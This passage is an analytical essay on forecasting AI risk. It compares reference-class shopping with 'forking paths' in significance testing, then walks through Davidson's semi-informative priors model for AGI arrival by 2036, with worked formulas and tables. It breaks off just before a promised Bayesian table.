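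Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Tetlock that a Greek exit is far less unusual than extinction from AI. They are right, but they also say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, a poor class should make an estimate vaguer, and it is hard to see where it stops being an estimate. Their own opening example relies on such a class. They expect readers to reject an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and the obvious reason to reject it is that aliens have not landed in any previous decade.

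Their case against precise numbers is stronger, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A government that dismisses the risk because it is "only" 0.38% is relying on a figure with no better basis than 12%. It still has to decide what to do about AI, but it doesn't need a precise probability to weigh how bad a mistake in each direction would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tournament forecasters' written reasons contained mostly speculation about how AI might behave, and no quantitative models of the outcome. This complicates the charge of reference class shopping, because many participants may never have derived their figures from a reference class. Yudkowsky's claim that people search for a class to fit a conclusion they already hold is plausible, but he bases it on his experience of arguments. Testing it would require knowing which class a forecaster would have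 used if the first one had produced an unwelcome number.

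## Forking paths in significance tests and in forecasts

Statisticians also ask what researchers who published an experiment would have done if the data had come out differently. If they would have run a different analysis, the one they ran can mislead, even if they were honest at every step. Some of this reasoning applies to forecasts.

### False positives from flexible analysis

Researcher degrees of freedom are the analytic choices that a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude and which outcome to report. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much four common ones raise the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting from groups of 20 people, and analysed each sample in every way that a given freedom allowed. They then counted the samples in which at least one analysis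 gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Freedom | Samples with a false positive |
|---|---|
| None (one planned test) | 5% |
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, let the effect differ by gender, or do neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four freedoms together | 60.7% |

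The four separate rates add up to only 41.5%. The combined rate is higher because a researcher can test each outcome with each pair of conditions, with or without the adjustment for gender.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. They reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). A song cannot change when someone was born. Every figure in the report was true, but the report was incomplete. The researchers had tested 34 students and reported on 20, because they dropped a third song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and had asked ten other questions that they didn't mention. The p-value was 0.33 without the adjustment they made for the age of each student's father.

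They blame ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with the desire for a result. In about 30 articles, they found that the cut-off for discarding a reaction time as too slow ranged from one second to five. None of these cut-offs is clearly wrong, so a researcher who wants a result can sincerely conclude that the cut-off that produces it is the right one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They had thought this was about as wrong as jaywalking, until the simulations showed them how much damage it did.

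### Four procedures

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher who runs only one test can still have this problem, although the name for the practice, p-hacking, suggests trying one analysis after another until something works. They distinguish four procedures, writing *y* for the data, *φ* for the analytic choices and *T* for the test. The last column below adds a counterpart from forecasting.

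| Procedure | In a significance test | In a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, *T*(*y*) | The question allows only one test | An official rule dictates the reference class |
| Pre-chosen test, *T*(*y*; *φ*) | The researcher picks one of several tests before seeing the data | The forecaster commits to a class and a formula before knowing what they give |
| Data-dependent test, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)) | The researcher runs one test but would have run another on different data | The forecaster does one calculation but would have changed the method if the number had looked wrong |
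| Fishing, *T*(*y*; *φ*<sub>best</sub>(*y*)) | The researcher runs many tests and reports the best | The forecaster tries many classes and publishes the one that suits |

Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly run data-dependent tests, and that critics are wrong to accuse them of fishing. A researcher can run a data-dependent test in good faith. One of their examples is a 2013 report by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all the other days. Another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest.

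If the women in Beall and Tracy's sample had worn a lot of red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have left those days out, as the other study did. A pattern in pink alone would also have fit their theory. They replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But one hypothesis about the world corresponds to many possible statistical tests, and Beall and Tracy had not publicly committed to any of them. A p-value is valid only if the researchers would have run the same test on whatever data they got. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman calls the problem "multiple potential testing" because the other possible tests count even though nobody ran them.

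Something similar can happen with the reference classes for human extinction. Suppose a sceptic uses the fossil record of mammal species, gets 0.0075%, finds this about right and publishes it. If the fossils had shown that mammal species last only 1,000 years, the same calculation would have given 7.5%. The sceptic might then have objected that other mammals have no medicine or technology, and turned to a different class. That objection is reasonable, but it is just as reasonable when the answer is 0.0075%, and then the sceptic never thinks of it.

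### How shopping differs from forking paths

Reference class shopping and forking paths overlap, but a forecaster can take a forking path without shopping. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, separates rules that are neutral about the result from rules that are biased by it. A researcher who rescales test scores whenever they are badly skewed follows a neutral rule. The decision to rescale creates a forking path because it depends on the data, but it doesn't depend on whether rescaling helps the hypothesis. A researcher who tries one rescaling after another until the p-value falls below 0.05 follows a biased rule.

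Shopping is always biased in this sense. A forecaster who drops a class after discovering that its records are unreliable has taken a forking path, while one who drops it because its estimate is 8% has shopped. Both may publish the same figure and give the same reason, so readers often can't tell which happened. Forecasters can also shop without noticing.

### Replies to the original argument

Rubin accepts that even neutral forks can raise the false-positive rate, but only within Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's school of statistics, which treats an error rate as a property of a long run of repeated studies. If a researcher's rules contain three two-way forks, the repetitions could involve eight different tests, and Rubin puts the false-positive rate at 33.66% instead of 5%. This is 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests gives a false positive.

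The 34% figure seems too high for a neutral rule, because a researcher who runs only one of the eight tests, chosen for reasons unrelated to the outcome, still gets a false positive about 5% of the time. The rate climbs towards 34% only if the researcher tends to end up with whichever test gives a significant result. Most of the harm therefore comes from the link between the choice and the result, which also makes reference class shopping harmful.

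Ronald Fisher, unlike Neyman and Pearson, read a p-value as evidence from the sample in hand, and Bayesians update on the data they have. Rubin argues that tests nobody ran are irrelevant on either view. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) extends the defence to p-hacking, arguing that an error rate belongs to the particular claim a researcher makes. Suppose someone tests in many European countries whether men and women differ in how much they like ice cream, and reports only the result for France. Readers may get a false idea of Europe, but the test for France still has a 5% error rate.

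That is consistent, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only selected results. If no country has a real difference and researchers report only significant differences, every reported result is false. Rubin grants that selective reporting can mislead people about theories by hiding contrary evidence, and forecasts can mislead in the same way. Laplace's rule does give 8% for ten feared technologies, but readers who want to know how likely extinction is also need to know why the forecaster showed them this class and not another.

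The Bayesian reply matters most here because estimates of AI risk are degrees of belief. It answers one part of the original complaint, since a forecast has no long run of repetitions and no significance threshold, and so no 5% error rate for flexible choices to raise to 61%. But the lack of repetition also means that a forecaster of events in 2100 can't use the best check, which is to repeat the study on a new sample with every choice fixed in advance. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who did this after finding a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception. The team had calculated a better than 99% chance of confirming the effect, but on a large new sample they got a p-value of 0.59.

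Bayesian methods don't make selection harmless either. Simmons and colleagues rejected them as a remedy because they require the researcher to make an additional choice, the prior. Gelman and Loken discuss an experiment on extrasensory perception in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time. Under a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the students could really beat chance is more than 99%. A flat prior is a bad choice here because earlier attempts to show such powers had mostly failed. Gelman and Loken add that a proper Bayesian analysis must use all the data, including the comparisons that the researcher did not highlight.

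Gelman admits in *In one of life's horrible ironies* that he co-wrote an earlier paper arguing that researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons. The two positions are compatible because the earlier paper assumes that the researcher puts all the comparisons into one model, which pulls extreme results towards the average.

Under Bayes' rule, how far a particular argument should change a reader's odds depends on how much more likely it was to appear in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If a campaigner would keep looking until some reference class gave a risk of at least 10%, and would find one in either world, the published 10% is equally likely in both and should not change the reader's odds. The same applies to a sceptic who would keep looking until a class gave less than 0.1%.

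### The argument against published estimates

Without the error rates, the case against published estimates of AI risk has four premises:

1. The analyst could defend several different choices.
2. Those choices change the answer a great deal.
3. The analyst makes them with the answer in view.
4. The analyst reports only one path.

If all four are true, the argument goes, the reported number says little beyond what the analyst already believed.

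Several choices are defensible, and even researchers with identical data make different ones. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. No two teams made the same major decisions. Forecasters of AI risk don't even share a dataset. Some reference classes are better than others, though, and excluding the weakest narrows the range of choices. Narayanan and Kapoor would exclude all reference classes, which would leave no calculation for a forecaster's choices to influence.

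The choices matter more in some cases than in others. The highest of the five extinction estimates in the reference class calculation is about 80,000 times the lowest. The immigration teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, but most clustered around zero. Someone therefore has to vary the choices to find out whether the answer is arbitrary, because a long list of open choices doesn't prove that it is.

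The claim that analysts report only one path is true of most headline figures, though many of those come with no path at all. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, like most of those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, came with no calculation to steer. Readers can treat such numbers as opinions, since they are openly presented that way. The argument applies more strongly to published models, which look like more than opinion. Some of these models let readers enter their own inputs, so readers can at least inspect the other paths.

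### Evidence that analysts choose by result

Forecasters can nearly always tell roughly what estimate a reference class will give before they choose it. A psychologist has to wait for the data, but anyone can see without doing the arithmetic that the Neanderthals will give a high estimate and the mammal record a low one. It is harder to establish whether knowing this influences which class forecasters choose.

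In psychology the evidence is good because researchers have admitted what they did. Simmons et al. report admissions among their own colleagues and cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists said they had looked at interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. But these researchers wanted a significant result so that they could publish. A forecaster may have no such incentive, though an existing opinion might influence the forecast.

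The immigration experiment is the most direct test of whether researchers' opinions affect their analysis. Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to conclude that it raises support for welfare, while teams against it tended to conclude the opposite. The raw difference was small, with an average estimated effect of 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. It was clearer among the more extreme results: 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience widened the gap in average effects to 0.085. Combinations of five design choices explained about two-thirds of the difference.

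Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that the finding depends on a coding error. The original analysis classified disciplines in a way that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect is no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no detectable effect in 81. The other three were the original authors' preferred version and two close variants.

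Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, stand by their conclusions and point out that the same critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, which they take as a sign of bias. That record might reflect how the critics choose studies to check, and it has no bearing on whether the four teams belong in the analysis. Few of the 71 teams opposed immigration, so a modest effect could exist without showing up reliably. The experiment is currently weak evidence that opinions steer analysis, and each side now accuses the other of biased analysis.

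For AI risk, the only evidence is testimony. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have noted that their modelling choices may be biased. Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* describes how people reacted when a well-known estimate split the risk into steps and came out fairly low. The forecaster felt social pressure to accept that the method was biased towards low answers. Sempere thought some weight should also go to the simpler explanation, that a catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong. If people search for flaws in a method only when they dislike its output, the estimates that survive will lean towards what they already believed.

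Sempere also suspects selection at an earlier stage, because people who find the case for AI catastrophe absurd usually work on something else, while those who find it convincing may spend years improving it. An analyst who chose fairly among the available arguments would then still be choosing from a slanted set. These are one person's impressions, largely of a community between 2016 and 2019. Sempere, whose estimate of doom was around 10%, admits to giving weight to a gut feeling that high estimates are wrong. A critic could say that this feeling steered the search for arguments against high estimates. Nobody has measured how often forecasters of AI risk choose a method for its result.

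### Ten estimates, one reported

A simple calculation shows how much selection could matter if it happens. Suppose an analyst has ten independent, equally defensible estimates of a risk. They centre on 0.1%, and their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between 0.01% and 1%.

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. Here that is 1.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 35. An analyst who always reports the highest estimate will typically publish about 3.5%, and one who always reports the lowest about 0.003%. Their published figures would differ by a factor of about 1,200 even though both did the same ten calculations. This kind of selection can affect doomsayers and sceptics equally. The difference is larger than the hundredfold gap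 quoted from the tournament, although ordinary disagreement could have produced that gap without any selection.

Choosing the highest estimate has a sizeable effect even when there are few to choose from. The higher of two is typically 3.7 times the centre, and the highest of 20 is about 74 times the centre.

Few analysts would deliberately report the most extreme number they could find. Someone who already believes the risk is 1% is more likely to choose whichever estimate seems most sensible. On average, the closest of the ten will be within a factor of about 1.5 of 1%, so the calculation will appear to confirm the belief even though the estimates centre on 0.1%. Someone who believes the risk is 50% will typically find no estimate above about 3.5%. The argument's conclusion is thus roughly right for opinions within the range of defensible estimates. An analyst whose opinion lies far outside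 that range has to change it or give up the calculation, and in that case the published number does provide new information.

Real estimates are rarely independent, since they share data and assumptions. If every pair of estimates has the same correlation *ρ*, part of each estimate's deviation from the centre is common to all ten. Selection can inflate the result only through the part that differs, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*) orders of magnitude, so the expected inflation falls to 1.54 × √(1 − *ρ*) orders of magnitude.

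| Correlation between estimates | Inflation in orders of magnitude | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 3.1 |

Simmons and colleagues note the same pattern in significance tests, where choosing between two outcomes produces fewer false positives the more closely the outcomes are related. But highly correlated estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Ten models that share one mistaken assumption will all be wrong, even though their similar estimates leave an analyst little to choose from.

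Psychologists who p-hack all push towards significance, so the literature fills up with false positives. But forecasters who favour their own opinions push their estimates in different directions, which widens the gap between camps. Averaging across the camps cancels some of this bias, unless most of the people who publish estimates lean the same way.

### When adjusting the inputs is legitimate

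An analyst who changes the inputs after seeing the output isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. If a model implied that AGI had almost certainly arrived by 1990, anyone would look for the faulty input. A statistician commenting on Gelman's post describes tumour data that differed strongly by the day of the week of the biopsy. Nobody would have planned to test for that, but the laboratory had been leaving Friday's samples in the freezer until Monday, and the delay affected them. The strange result led the analyst to a fault that anyone could confirm by asking how the laboratory worked.

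People can also be surer of a conclusion than of the assumptions that lead to it. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for moving back and forth between principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and Tom Davidson openly works this way in building a prior for the arrival of AGI. Gelman and Loken likewise consider it good practice in experiments to refine a hypothesis in light of the data, and say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. But they object to treating the resulting p-value as strong evidence.

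The equivalent mistake in forecasting is to count one opinion twice. Suppose a reader starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and learns that a trusted forecaster's informal opinion is 10% (odds of 1 to 9). A reader who moves all the way to 10% has multiplied the odds by 11 because of that opinion. The forecaster then publishes a model that also gives 10%. The model may justify a further update if the forecaster chose the inputs without regard to the output, but it adds no evidence beyond the opinion if the forecaster adjusted them until the model gave 10%. A reader who mistakes the adjusted model for independent evidence of the same strength will multiply the odds by 11 again and end up at 121 to 99, or 55%.

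Most real cases fall in between, because the forecaster has changed some inputs for reasons that would be good whatever the output. Readers can judge this better if the forecaster also publishes the model's original output. If the estimate rose from 1% to 10% because the forecaster corrected a clear error in the data, the new figure deserves more trust than the old one. But if the forecaster changed the inputs only because 1% seemed too low, the 1% was the only independent information the model provided, and readers who are shown only the 10% never see it.

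## Choosing a prior for the arrival of AGI

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from reference classes and the growth of the field, deliberately ignoring what AI systems of the time could do. The forecast is now dated, but it remains the clearest published example of a timeline based on reference classes. Unlike most published timelines, it shows how the forecaster got from a set of past cases to a date, and it includes enough intermediate figures for readers to redo it with other choices.

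Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI by 2036 if no one has built it by the end of 2020. He used the usual definition of AGI but added the condition that it cost no more than a human would. He treated the result as a prior, which readers should update on evidence about AI itself.

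### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. The past success rate is 100%, but three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Updating on the record then gives the rule of succession:

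probability of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

This is the same correction as in the extinction estimates, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For a run of failures, it follows from treating all values of *p* as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of another failure after *n* failures, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance of a success is 1/(*n* + 2).

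If each year since 1956 was a failed attempt at AGI, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which equals 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule makes AGI implausibly likely in the years just after 1956. It gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success, so the founders of AI should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, though the 2036 figure stays at about 20% either way. The rule works badly when people have other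 reasons to expect something to last. For example, it would give a month-old building only a 50% chance of standing for another month.

This is a sound reason to change an input, because anyone can see that 50% is far too high for the first year of research, whatever they believe about 2036.

### The four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's basic model, in which every trial has the same unknown chance of success, but allowed four inputs to vary.

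The first-trial probability is the chance that AGI arrives on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For yearly trials, Davidson preferred 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has one, the imaginary success. If the first-trial probability is 1/*k* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*k* + *n*/*v*). After 100 failures, an estimate that started at 1/100 drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the drop too small with ten and too large with a tenth, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested that if several reference classes seem relevant and imply different things about how hard AGI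 is, the starting estimate is shaky and failures should move it more.

Failures before the start year don't count. Davidson mostly used 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, but also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2% for any first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/50. Davidson replies that technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count as a small fraction of a modern one. The years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 trials, depending on whether one weights them by population, economic growth or technological progress. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including these trials lowers the 2036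 estimate from 4.2% to around 3%.

The fourth input is the definition of a trial. Besides using calendar years, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and as a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so these definitions fit more trials into the years before 2036.

### A formula for AGI by 2036

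With one virtual success and yearly trials, the whole model reduces to one line. After *n* failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n*). Multiplying 16 such fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n* + 15) for 16 more failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore 16/(*k* + *n* + 15). If *s* is the start year, the number of failures by the end of 2020 is 2020 − *s*, so

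probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 = 16 / (*k* − 1 + 2036 − *s*).

For *k* = 300 and *s* = 1956, this is 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches the figure in Davidson's table. Setting *k* = 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

With one virtual success, there is an even chance of AGI within the first *k* − 1 years of trying. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the median time to AGI is therefore about 300 years, with wide uncertainty. When *k* is that large, the start year hardly matters, and moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. When *k* is 50, the same move raises it from 12% to 19%.

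The record of failure also contributes little to a low estimate under this formula. Someone who starts at 1/300 and ignores all 64 failed years gets 5.1% by 2036, compared with 4.2% if they count them. Someone who starts at 1/1000 gets at most 1.6%, even with no failures. In this model, people who think AGI is very unlikely soon must get most of their confidence from a belief that it would take centuries from the start, rather than from the decades of broken promises they sometimes cite.

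### The four reference classes

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability because it matters most. The 2036 figures below come from the formula, with a start year of 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Above 0.5%; estimates of 4.2% and 12% | Most informative |
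| Transformative technologies | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Technologies that fields are now pursuing | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The first class consists of feasible but ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson lists successes such as the periodic table, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the standard model of particle physics. These took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson took 1/50 as the optimistic estimate. The conservative estimate of 1/300 allows for AGI being harder than the listed successes and for the list omitting failed projects. The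 lower bound of 1/3000 comes from a judgement that AGI deserved at least a 3% chance within a century of sustained effort.

For transformative technologies, Davidson counted two events, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is one per 5,000, and a first-trial probability of 1/5000 gives only 0.3% by 2036. But Davidson assumed that such events are more likely in years when technology advances faster, which raises the bound to 1/130 and the 2036 figure to 7.7%. The assumption is reasonable, since a year in the Stone Age offered fewer chances of a breakthrough than a recent one. It also multiplies the answer by 24 without changing the reference class. (In a shorter summary, Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the limit for this class is 9%, which corresponds to 1/100.)

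The class of technologies now being pursued can be used to check whether a prior for AGI is overconfident. If AGI gets a decent probability because a scientific field is pursuing it, the goals of other fields should get one too, and the total number of expected arrivals must stay believable. Davidson supposed that fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than 0.5 of them would be expected to arrive within ten years. That limits the average annual chance for each technology to 1/200. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to this level after a century of failure, so the limit on the first-trial probability is 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 arrivals lowers that limit to 1/300. Both expectations are guesses, and Davidson put little trust in the exact numbers.

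The data are best for mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts had studied how long notable conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. AGI might resemble a conjecture if it depends on one deep insight, but Davidson doubted this. The estimate also depends on whether the 1/170 is lowered to account for 64 years of failure to build AGI. The formula does this and gives 6.4%, while a fixed annual rate of 1/170 would give 9%.

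Davidson weighed the four classes by judgement rather than by a formula, and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. That range implies a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%.

### The published range

Changing the definition of a trial moved the central estimate more than any remaining choice. Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, and estimated from counts of published papers that AI was growing by about 11%. At that rate, each calendar year counts as about two and a half trials. Replacing the 16 future years in the formula with 40 trials, and the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 with 200, gives a probability of 40/499, or 8%, about twice the figure for calendar years. Other sources put the growth of AI research between 3% and 21% a year, which would give probabilities between 3.2% and 11%.

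For trials based on computing power, Davidson needed a rough estimate of how much AGI might require. He averaged four approaches, some of which compare the training of an AI system with the computation in a human brain over 30 years, or in the nervous systems of all our ancestors. He also averaged two guesses about the cost of the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 15%.

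| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For the overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that implied AGI would probably have arrived before 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036, and aggressive ones gave 18%. Davidson set the weights by intuition and said that others using the same framework would get different results. These figures come from a few hand-picked combinations of inputs, so they don't show the spread of results across all combinations.

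If AGI might be impossible to build, a higher first-trial probability can lower the estimated chance of AGI by 2036. Suppose someone initially gives a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. A first-trial probability of 1/50 then leads to a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 leads to 5.9%. At 1/10, the failure to build AGI since 1956 is so surprising that the probability that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 67%.

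### How much the classes constrain the answer

The most influential reference class also has the clearest selection bias. Davidson's list contains only successes because he searched for impressive achievements. In his conservative estimate, he corrected for this by dividing the first-trial probability by three, but that factor is a guess because nobody had counted the failures.

According to Davidson, the median successful project took 75 years. If the list omitted no failures, half of all such projects would succeed within 75 years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and roughly a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. With one unlisted failure for each success, only a quarter would succeed in that time, and the chance falls to about 5%. With nine failures for each success, it falls to about 1%. These estimates span most of Davidson's published range, and a historian of science could defend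 any of the three ratios, depending on which abandoned projects they considered serious.

The dates on the list also involve choices. For solar panels, Davidson counts from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when they supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. For steam engines, he counts from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam generated 80% of power in the United States. Both entries measure how long an existing invention took to spread. Researchers are still trying to invent AGI, and the time from a field's first attempts to a working invention could be shorter or longer than the time it then takes to spread.

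Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon, and the delay between the idea of a technology and its realisation. The report doesn't calculate probabilities for these classes, but its formula can be applied to them. Davidson's note lists six ancient ambitions, of which people have achieved only the moon landing. If that is one success in six over 2,000 years, the first-trial probability is about 1/10,000 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.16%. Computers took about a century to get from Charles Babbage's designs to Alan Turing's, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/101 and an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. The two estimates differ by a factor of 56. Giving ancient years less weight would narrow the gap, but would require choosing how much less.

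Davidson deliberately included some classes that pointed towards high probabilities and some that pointed towards low ones. This is much better than looking for classes on one side. It doesn't make the set representative, though, because the forecaster has to decide what counts as balanced. He also explains that he chose these four because he could derive usable constraints from them, and not because they were the most relevant. An explainer by a research organisation, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), likewise concludes that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the result. (The explainer gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. That is really the chance by 2036, and a first-trial probability of 4% would give 15%.)

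Davidson also says that he adjusted some inputs in light of the output. A footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's site gives an example. He considered combining two assumptions about computing power: that AGI needs at least as much as a human brain uses in two weeks, and that it has an even chance of arriving by the time developers use as much as a brain does in 30 years. He decided against this partly because it gave a 30% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036. His other reasons were respectable, including that the two assumptions fit together badly, but readers can't know whether they would have been enough if the combination had given 10%. He does disclose what the rejected version produced, which few forecasters do.

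When Davidson set the inputs, he also knew what the head of his organisation believed, which could have influenced his choices. He chose 2036 partly because Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Nothing indicates that this affected the result, and Davidson's central estimate was slightly lower.

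The first-trial probability is supposed to describe what someone should have believed in 1956, but anyone choosing it in 2021 already knew that AGI had not arrived and could not fully set that knowledge aside. If that knowledge made 1/300 seem more sensible than 1/50, AGI's failure to arrive lowered the estimate twice, once through the choice of first-trial probability and again through the 64 failed trials.

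One commenter on a copy of the explainer *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* made a more basic objection, that research has no clear "first trial", so its probability is meaningless and the framework useless. The model needs only a probability distribution over how long AGI might take, and a first-trial probability is a compact way to describe one, so the criticism is fair only if one takes the trials literally. Davidson also tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first century held at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. These changes made less than a twofold difference, while the estimates from the first reference class alone range from 0.5% to 12%.

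### When direct evidence takes over

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) reviewed timeline models and reported that Epoch AI's team rated Davidson's the best of those based on an outside view. The reviewed models based on AI development itself predicted shorter timelines. By 2026, forecasters were relying mainly on what they had seen AI systems do, which is evidence Davidson left out.

Strangely, leaving it out can lower the estimate even as AI improves. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, ten years remain, so the numerator in the formula falls from 16 to 10 and the estimate for calendar years drops from 4.2% to 2.6%. The isolated person becomes more doubtful during six years in which AI improved enormously, because the only news they get about results is that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson anticipated part of this. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower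 his overall estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The base rate for conjectures is out of date for a different reason. It measures how quickly mathematicians solved problems without AI, and AI systems now prove open conjectures themselves. More recent data would probably give a higher rate than 1 in 170, but because the increase would come from progress in AI, using it would bring evidence about AI into a prior meant to exclude it. Davidson had already made one exception to this rule when he used measurements of progress in image recognition to compare the value of research with that of computing power, and he admitted that this was not strictly allowed.

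Davidson describes two situations in which a prior of this kind stops being useful. One is when people can measure their progress and how fast they are making it, as with the number of transistors on a chip. The other is when success would have obvious precursors, so that their absence rules out success in the near term. For example, we can tell without a base rate that there will be no large city on Mars next year.

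Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be. The table applies it to the lowest and highest figures from Davidson's first reference class, 0.5% and 12%, using the same evidence for both.

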